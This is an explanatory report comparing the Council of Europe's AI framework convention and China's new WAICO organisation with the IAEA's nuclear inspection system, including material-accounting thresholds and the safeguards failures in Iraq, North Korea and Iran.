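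The convention commits each party to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225). Seven principles make this commitment somewhat more specific: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The convention does not list forbidden products or set technical limits.

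If a welfare office uses an AI system to choose whose benefits to investigate, the convention requires the government to have a procedure for identifying and reducing the risks to claimants' rights, and to keep records of it. Where appropriate, the government must also require tests before the office first uses the system and after any significant change. Claimants must be able to find out enough about the system to contest a decision that relied on it, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. If a chatbot handles a claimant's enquiry, the claimant should normally be told that it is not a person.

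Each government must also consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that they need a ban or a moratorium, but the convention leaves that decision to the government.

The convention uses qualifications such as "where appropriate" throughout, and it lets parties "adopt or maintain" the measures it calls for, so a country that already has good laws might not have to change any of them. This makes the convention easy to join and hard to violate. Its duties still have some value because a judge, a regulator or an opposition party can hold a government to a legal commitment, which nobody can do with the OECD's questionnaire.

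### Companies, security services and unreleased models

The convention treats a company acting for a public authority like the authority itself. For other companies, a government may either apply the convention's principles and duties to them directly or address the risks they create through "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do when it signs or ratifies, and may change its declaration later.

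This choice was a compromise between negotiators who wanted the treaty to cover companies and those, notably the United States, who wanted to limit it to the public sector. The compromise lets countries with very different laws join the same treaty. The EU can point to its AI Act, which already regulates private developers. Another party might rely on consumer law, guidance and voluntary promises by industry. That party could not ignore companies, but no outside body can rule that its measures are inadequate. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, since private firms build most of the leading models.

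The convention also gives governments a broad exemption for national security. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Each government decides what counts as national security, so one country might treat face recognition at railway stations as ordinary policing and another as counter-terrorism. The convention does not cover national defence at all, much as the UN panel's remit excludes military AI.

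The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and keep it in its own laboratory without the convention applying to most of that work. The exclusion protects ordinary research from paperwork, but it also leaves out the stage of development that worries supporters of an AI inspectorate, who fear that a model could be dangerous before its release.

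### Reports to a conference

The convention's international body is the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of the states that have joined. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The Conference decides the format of these reports.

It may discuss problems, including the effects of the declarations on private companies, and recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. It may also hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes amicably. It has no experts of its own to check reports and no procedure for finding a party in breach. Governments therefore describe their own conduct, as companies do in the OECD's register, but governments have a legal duty to reply.

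The Conference might still make good use of the reports. If one party describes a strict licensing system for companies and another lists three voluntary codes, other delegates can ask the second government to justify its approach. The reports' usefulness depends heavily on their format, as the vague answers to the OECD's first questionnaire suggest. The Conference would learn much more if it asked governments for the number of systems tested, complaints received and uses halted.

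The Conference cannot tighten the rules the way parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten limits on chemicals. It can propose amendments or give its opinion on them, but the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve the text and every party must then accept it before it takes effect. A single government can therefore block an update indefinitely, which is an odd arrangement for a technology that changes so quickly. The general wording of the duties partly makes up for this, since a principle such as reliability can apply to systems that nobody had imagined in 2024.

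### Five ratifications

Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

The convention gained ten signatories on the first day, including the EU, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania on 15 June 2026. By then the convention had about twenty signatories.

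Ratification has been slower. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reached EU governments on 3 June 2025, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing. The Dutch Treaty Database gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention was not yet in effect in mid-2026. To be in force by the end of November, it would have needed its fifth ratification by 31 July, which is unlikely given how long the EU took.

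The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. EU countries have left signing to the EU. If they continue to do so, the three will have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The United States signed the convention under the Biden administration but has not ratified it, so it has no duty to report or to apply the principles. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties. The preamble refers to cooperation with states that "share the same values", and the procedure for joining lets existing parties decide which states meet that description.

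### WAICO's Council and Secretariat

WAICO has no such entry test. Its founding agreement is open to all states, according to Anna Sytnik's article *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("Intellectual Majority") in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. She based the article on the text of the agreement published by Russia's foreign ministry. Sytnik directs a Russian research organisation and sits on an expert council for BRICS, a group of eleven large developing economies. Because she might be expected to defend the new body, her criticisms of it are more credible.

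According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Governments signed the agreement establishing it almost a year later. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its aims include making AI safe, promoting international cooperation and narrowing the digital divide.

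WAICO has two permanent organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Each member has one vote in the Council. Members try to decide by consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough. If the two-thirds rule counts all 38 members, a decision would need 26 votes and any 13 members could block it. China alone could neither block a decision nor pass one. At least a dozen African states have signed, so they would have considerable influence if they voted together.

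Members must consider regional balance when they choose the Council's chair and staff the Secretariat, but Sytnik points out that the agreement does not require rotation between regions. She also warns that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. Officials who write the first draft of a work programme usually influence it more than a minister who sees it the week before the vote, and poorer members have fewer people to send to Shanghai.

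The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. If two members disagree about what the agreement means, they consult each other, with no compulsory arbitration if the talks fail.

WAICO's members pay annual contributions. With the Council's approval, it may also accept donations from governments, companies, individuals and others, and it may earn income from joint projects. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not cap any one donor's share, require a public register of donations or provide a procedure for conflicts of interest. The UN panel also depends on donations but must disclose them. A Chinese technology company could in principle pay for much of a WAICO programme on cloud computing and then bid to supply it. The Council could adopt financial rules to prevent this, but it does not have to.

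### From 29 signatories to 38

The 29 countries that signed on 16 July 2026 are mostly African and Asian. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists them all. Twelve are in Asia, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, and ten are in Africa, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. The other seven are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela in Latin America, and Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe.

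More countries signed within weeks, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, counted 37 signatories by 7 August. Sytnik reports that five days later China's foreign minister put the number at 38.

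The larger developing countries are divided. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, but Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, they welcomed the AI conference in Shanghai in their declaration but did not mention WAICO, which governments had founded just before the conference. Sytnik attributes India's absence to its wish to speak for the global South itself. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was considering an invitation.

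WAICO's members can join other bodies too. Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes, and Brazil and Senegal belong to the OECD's partnership on AI. A small government may see joining several organisations as an easy way to find out which are useful.

### What took effect on 26 November

On 6 November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China would continue working to get the organisation up and running, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports.

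Russia accepted the agreement next, or soon after. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting it and instructing the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of members. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published on Klerk, a Russian site for accountants, then gave 26 November as the date both for the Russian decree and for the agreement's entry into force.

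26 November is almost certainly the date the decree took effect. Many Russian government decrees take effect once seven full days have passed since publication, which for a decree published on 18 November means the 26th. An international agreement of this kind normally enters into force when a set number of states have notified the government that keeps the record. China had ratified only twenty days before 26 November, and Klerk mentions no country other than Russia that had accepted the agreement since. Sytnik also wrote that many founders had yet to finish ratifying. The evidence therefore shows a step in Russian law, but does not establish that the agreement is in force for all 38 signatories, or even between Russia and China.

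Members' representatives had met in Beijing by the end of November, without waiting for this to be settled. *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, calls the meeting WAICO's first summit, although the Iranian delegation consisted of officials from the foreign ministry and a vice-president's office. The delegation proposed a department for AI ethics and called for all countries to have affordable access to models and computing power. Unless the agreement was already in force, the meeting could prepare decisions for the Council but probably could not take them on its behalf.

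One of the Iranian officials also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed 168 pupils at a school. WAICO is poorly suited to handling such a charge because its agreement covers only civilian AI, neither country is a member, and it has no investigators.

### No power to inspect, test or sanction

Neither the Conference of the Parties nor WAICO can inspect a developer, test a model or penalise a state for breaking its commitments. The table compares their powers in more detail, and its WAICO entries follow Sytnik's account of the agreement.

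| Power | Council of Europe convention | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Require information | Reports from governments, the first within two years | None described |
| Inspect companies or data centres | None | None described |
| Test AI models | None; governments must require tests where appropriate | None described |
| Penalise a breach | None | None described |
| Settle a dispute | Negotiation or another peaceful means that the parties choose | Consultation, without compulsory arbitration |

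The Conference of the Parties has one power that resembles a penalty. It may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the Council's basic principles. This restriction punishes conduct outside the convention and could not be used against a member in good standing that had let its police misuse AI.

The convention can nevertheless lead to inspections within a country. Each party must designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance and ensure it has the powers, expertise and money to do so. A data protection authority could fill this role and demand a ministry's records. Its powers would depend on national law and would not extend beyond the country's borders.

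People in the Council of Europe's member states can also go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind governments and are the strongest enforcement available to people in Europe. Someone wronged by a government's use of AI could bring a case there after trying the national courts. But the Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, not the AI convention, and it has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States.

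### Access to AI for developing countries

WAICO's supporters are mainly concerned that most countries have little say over AI and little access to it, and they are not trying to build an inspectorate. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance while the technology is developing faster than the rules. António Guterres similarly said at the Shanghai conference in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table," as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN panel's report supports this complaint.

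The UN already gives 193 countries a seat, so representation alone would not require a new organisation. Sytnik offers a better reason, which is that the UN can help states agree on principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use a model. WAICO is supposed to train specialists, run joint projects, coordinate standards and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

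The United States has strengthened this case. It had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to two of the newest models from the American developer Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. A government in Africa or Central Asia could reasonably conclude that access to American AI depends on decisions in Washington, and look for a second supplier. Analysts quoted in the article expect China to offer cheaper models and models that anyone can download and run.

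The concrete offers are modest so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in cooperation with regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. If shared equally among the other 37 founding members, the training would come to 27 places each per year, and countries outside WAICO may want some too. The weather-warning system could save lives in countries prone to floods, but China could supply it without a treaty.

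Xi made these promises on China's behalf, and members do not appear to have a right to them under the agreement. Computing power, which Iran's delegate asked for, will be harder to provide, because China has far less of it than the United States and its own developers are short of advanced chips. WAICO will have been useful to poorer members if it gets them something they could not have negotiated with China on their own, such as open bidding for contracts or shared rights to the results of joint research.

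### Chinese influence and missing members

Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service expects China to get most of the benefits of WAICO. According to its assessment, reported in LB.ua's *Китай просуває власну модель управління ШІ через нову міжнародну організацію* (2026), Beijing wants to use access to Chinese AI to gain long-term influence and to spread its approach to regulation without open pressure. The service adds that membership will deepen Russia's dependence on Chinese technology. Ukraine is at war with Russia, a founding member, so the service has strong reason to judge WAICO harshly.

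Sytnik describes how such influence could work. For years, China has proposed technical standards, started committees to write them, placed its experts and companies in standards bodies, and written Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes. China could pursue this policy multilaterally through WAICO. A ministry whose staff trained in China and whose first systems came from Chinese suppliers would find Chinese standards easiest to adopt, even if it had an equal vote on them in the Council.

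Some of the features that critics mention matter less than they seem, since every organisation needs a host and keeping the record of members is mostly clerical work. Staffing and funding will be a better test, and neither was settled when the agreement was signed. If Chinese officials fill the senior posts and Chinese donors pay for most projects, members' equal votes will count for little. There is no evidence on this yet because WAICO has barely begun to operate.

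A more definite weakness is that WAICO has no permanent, independent scientific body. It intends to help align rules and technical standards for AI, so its Council will need advice on questions such as whether a proposed safety test measures anything useful. That advice would come from the Secretariat or from the members with the most experts, above all China. Iran's ethics department would not be independent either if it were an ordinary part of the Secretariat. The Council could use the UN panel's reports, but the panel is not allowed to recommend standards, so someone in WAICO would still have to turn its findings into technical advice.

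Sytnik calls the absence of every G7 and EU country predictable. WAICO can train officials and run agricultural projects without them, but it cannot set rules for frontier AI that apply to the leading American companies. WAICO includes China, home to most of the leading developers outside the United States, but the agreement as Sytnik describes it places no safety duties on those developers. A standard that WAICO recommended would apply to Chinese developers only if the Chinese government chose to enforce it.

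China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in an article before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The American government has been building and leading its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment among trusted partners. Its members include India and the United Arab Emirates.

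Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica, which it joined in June 2026, and WAICO, whose agreement it signed in July. Neither group's rules forbade this. Sytnik reports that the United States has since drafted, but not issued, a warning that countries in the American coalition may lose their place if they also join the rival Chinese system. If the United States acts on the warning, the penalty for joining WAICO would be heavier than any that WAICO or the Council of Europe's conference can impose for breaking a commitment on AI.

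## The International Atomic Energy Agency: how inspection works and where it has failed

The IAEA has the inspection powers that both AI treaties lack, which is why many proposals for governing AI borrow its name. Its inspectors enter nuclear plants, measure the material there and report to a board of governments, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 sites, and the agency reached conclusions about 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). But the agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s and could not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Since June 2025 it has not known what happened to enough Iranian uranium for about ten weapons.

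Inspection is necessary because civilian and military programmes use the same materials. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%, but the same kind of enrichment plant can produce both. A reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can separate this plutonium from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb. Banning the technology would have deprived most countries of nuclear power, so governments chose to allow it and check how each country uses it.

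### Four layers of law

An inspector's right to enter a plant comes from several legal texts. The oldest is the agency's Statute, which seventy states signed on 26 October 1956 and which took effect in July 1957. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, called the new agency unique in several respects, first of all because it combined promotion with control.

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone who works with nuclear material. But this applies only to projects that the agency supports and to activities that states have asked it to safeguard, so a country that requested neither could join the agency without ever being inspected.

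The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed much of this gap. As the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains, the treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires it to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities so that the IAEA can verify this promise. In return, all parties keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and agree to share technology. They also promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, though no organisation verifies that they do.

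The treaty also gives countries a commercial reason to accept inspection. No party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved, so a country that wants to import a reactor and its fuel will usually have to admit inspectors.

Before inspectors can enter a plant under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a standard text from 1971. These agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but for decades inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board approved as a model in 1997, gives inspectors more ways to look for what states have left out. It binds only states that accept it, and 136 had done so by about 2021, according to an IAEA brochure.

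| Legal text | Who accepts it | What an inspector may see |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (1957) | Every IAEA member | Projects the agency supports, and activities that states ask it to safeguard |
| NPT, Article III (1970) | Every party without nuclear weapons | Nothing directly; the state must conclude a safeguards agreement |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Each of these states separately | Records and nuclear material at declared sites; other places through a special inspection, normally with the state's consent |
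| Additional Protocol (from 1997) | States that choose to | Information on uranium mines, research and equipment-making; any part of a nuclear site at a day's notice or less; other places where the agency has questions |

Even a comprehensive agreement has exceptions. The full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover mines and ore mills. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency. Countries with very little nuclear material could sign a protocol that suspended most of the procedures, including inspections. The Board recognised this weakness in 2005 and tightened the protocol's standard text.

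### The countries with nuclear weapons

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but all five have accepted them voluntarily, partly to answer the complaint that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each offers the agency a list of civilian plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect. A state can withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement.

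The agency's conclusions about these countries are correspondingly narrow. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the agency found that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or had been properly withdrawn. Nuclear-weapon states also have narrower Additional Protocols. Britain's (UK government, 2018) requires it to report on certain nuclear activities only where they involve a country without nuclear weapons.

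India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Their agreements with the IAEA cover only specified plants and materials, often ones that another country supplied on condition that they be inspected. None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, or are widely believed to have them, opens its whole nuclear programme to inspectors.

The practical argument for this arrangement is that safeguards exist to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and counting the fuel at an American power station would reveal little about a country that already has thousands of warheads. But the arrangement also means that the states with the most dangerous programmes face the least inspection. The five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, which has to act when another state breaks the rules.

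### From a declaration to a conclusion

Inspection starts with a state declaring all the nuclear material that safeguards cover and sending the agency the design of each plant. States once had to provide a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build, which gives inspectors time to plan their measurements and to check during construction that the building matches the design.

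The operator then divides the plant into accounting areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically stops to measure what is there. The national authority passes these accounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the plant's records and check the material for themselves. At most reactors, checking is fairly simple because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, inspectors have to weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory, and every measurement has some error.

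Inspectors leave seals and cameras in place to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't keep the container shut. If the seal on a store of spent fuel is intact and the cameras have recorded nothing unusual, inspectors don't need to measure all the fuel again.

Environmental samples help inspectors find activities that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Finding highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel usually leads to an investigation, because the particles might have come from contaminated imported equipment and the sample cannot show how much material the plant produced.

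At headquarters, analysts combine the inspection results with satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments. They work out the routes by which each country could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrate inspections on those routes. By the end of 2019 the agency had a tailored plan for each of 131 states, which together held 97% of the nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards (IAEA, 2020).

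Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state's nuclear material. If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency may conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it normally limits the conclusion to declared material. The broader conclusion still depends on finding no sign of undeclared material or activities, and the IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance.

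### Eight kilograms and one month

The agency needs to decide how small a loss it should be able to detect, and how quickly. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, which allows for losses during manufacture and distinguishes the unit from a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, which is not especially cautious for a country with a good bomb design, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

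The timeliness goals set how soon the agency should detect a loss of nuclear material, based on how long a state would need to turn that material into weapon parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions behind these goals: the state already has all the secret workshops it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

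| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium quickly because a prepared state could convert it for use in a weapon in days or weeks. Spent fuel allows more time because it is intensely radioactive and needs reprocessing first. The agency may also accept longer detection times where it has already found no sign of undeclared activity.

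### When the measurement error exceeds a bomb

Inspectors test a plant's accounts with a simple equation:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 530 kg at the end. The equation leaves 20 kg unaccounted for. That is two and a half significant quantities, but the plutonium may not have been taken, because scales and chemical tests are never exact and some plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks.

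A hypothetical plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would be about the size planned for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. If the overall measurement error has a standard deviation of 1% of that amount, or 80 kg, the recorded and measured amounts would differ by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three, even with no theft.

Inspectors have to choose how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they must set the alarm at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A theft of exactly 132 kg would then go unnoticed half the time, because random error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. To have a 95% chance of detection, the theft must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger. The total is 3.3 standard deviations:

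3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg = 33 significant quantities

A thief who took 8 kg during the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Detecting that theft with 95% confidence would require reducing the measurement error from the assumed 1% to about 0.03%.

More frequent accounting makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the plant balanced its accounts every month, it would handle about 667 kg each time. A 1% error would be 6.7 kg, and the detection threshold would fall to 22 kg, or fewer than three significant quantities. This calculation is optimistic, because material inside the equipment is hard to measure while the plant is running. A slow theft is also much harder to detect. Someone who removed two-thirds of a kilogram each month would have 8 kg after a year, and a badly calibrated instrument would repeat the same error every month.

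For this reason the agency doesn't rely on accounting alone at large plants. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave, seals protect finished containers, and inspectors check the plant's design for hidden pipes. Inspectors can also stay on site while a reprocessing plant operates. A thief would have to falsify the accounts or stay within their margin of error, and also get the material past the other controls. These controls make theft much harder, but nobody can reliably calculate the overall probability of detecting it. Even if a theft were detected promptly, governments might have only a few weeks to respond, because the plutonium is already separated.

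### Budget and staff

The IAEA is a fairly small organisation, with about 2,500 employees and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s. More than a third of the budget went to safeguards, and the rest to other work such as nuclear safety and technical help for poorer countries. The 14,000 days in the field average about ten per site, though a reprocessing plant gets far more and a small laboratory far fewer.

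Members must pay contributions on a scale similar to the UN's, and a state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. The IAEA complained in its brochure that funding for safeguards had not kept pace with demand. Its workload grows whenever a country builds a nuclear plant, but governments can raise the budget only by a two-thirds majority. It has responded partly by automating measurements and making fewer routine visits to countries where it has no concerns.

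### From inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. Of the Board's 35 members, 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report the matter to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

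Most Board decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. But the governments on the Board judge the evidence, and they may delay acting on a finding to give diplomacy more time. The Statute requires the Board to report a breach but does not set a deadline.

The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision, but it has no duty to act on a report from the Board. The IAEA's own penalties are mild, and a state that can build its own centrifuges would lose little from them. The agency can stop its assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend a member's rights if two-thirds of the General Conference agree.

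A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends when it leaves the treaty.

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are the best-known cases in which this system failed. They are not a fair sample of the agency's work, because nobody can count the governments that decided against a secret programme for fear of discovery. The IAEA's glossary calls this deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

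### Iraq: the wrong buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, and some at sites Iraq had never declared.

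After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel for a single bomb. It hoped to do much of the work between two inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council required it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors soon found equipment for enriching uranium, with the help of intelligence from other governments. In July the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iraq in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

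The inspectors counted the declared material correctly but missed the undeclared activity, because they had neither the information nor, in practice, the access to look elsewhere. Enforcement was unusually strong afterwards, but it depended on a military defeat and rare agreement among the permanent members of the Security Council.

The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme changed the agency's methods. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Additional Protocol in 1997. Through the same programme, it began asking states for plant designs earlier and using environmental sampling more widely. An undeclared plant is now harder to hide, but a state with a nuclear programme like Iraq's could still refuse the protocol.

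### North Korea: a correct suspicion

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples from its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a longer period, so it had probably produced more than it admitted.

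In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection of two North Korean sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. The waste could reveal how much plutonium the country's reprocessing plant had produced. Later that month the United States showed the agency's Board of Governors satellite images of one site, and the Board backed the request. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

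The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, reluctant to pressure its neighbour, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but the agreement postponed the full investigation of past plutonium production.

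This arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. By the end of December, North Korea had broken the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming that it had already served almost all of its three months' notice in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, and the Council again imposed no penalty. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

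The inspectors had detected the discrepancy within months of starting by chemically analysing a few samples. Access failed when North Korea refused the special inspection, and enforcement failed when the Council did not compel it to comply. The seals and cameras also worked in 2002, because the world knew at once that the freeze had ended. Inspectors returned for a time after a later agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. In its report for 2019, the IAEA could say only that it was monitoring the programme from outside and staying ready to return.

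### Iran: inspections interrupted by war

Iran's case has lasted longest, and at different times the problem has been detection, access or enforcement. Iran concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. After several years of investigation, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia were then willing to vote for sanctions.

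A 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept much closer monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded its limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Meanwhile, inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb.

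On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully with that investigation. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. The date of the finding comes from the agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The Arms Control Association gives June 2026, when the Board passed a later resolution.

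Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and would need only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade. The agency aims to detect any diversion of this kind of material within a month. By November 2026 it had been unable to verify the stockpile for about 17 months.

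Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for restoring inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution demanding information. A new war began in February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear sites. Inspectors have recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, where they worked in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

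Shortly before the 2025 war, Iran first mentioned another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which the agency has never inspected. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

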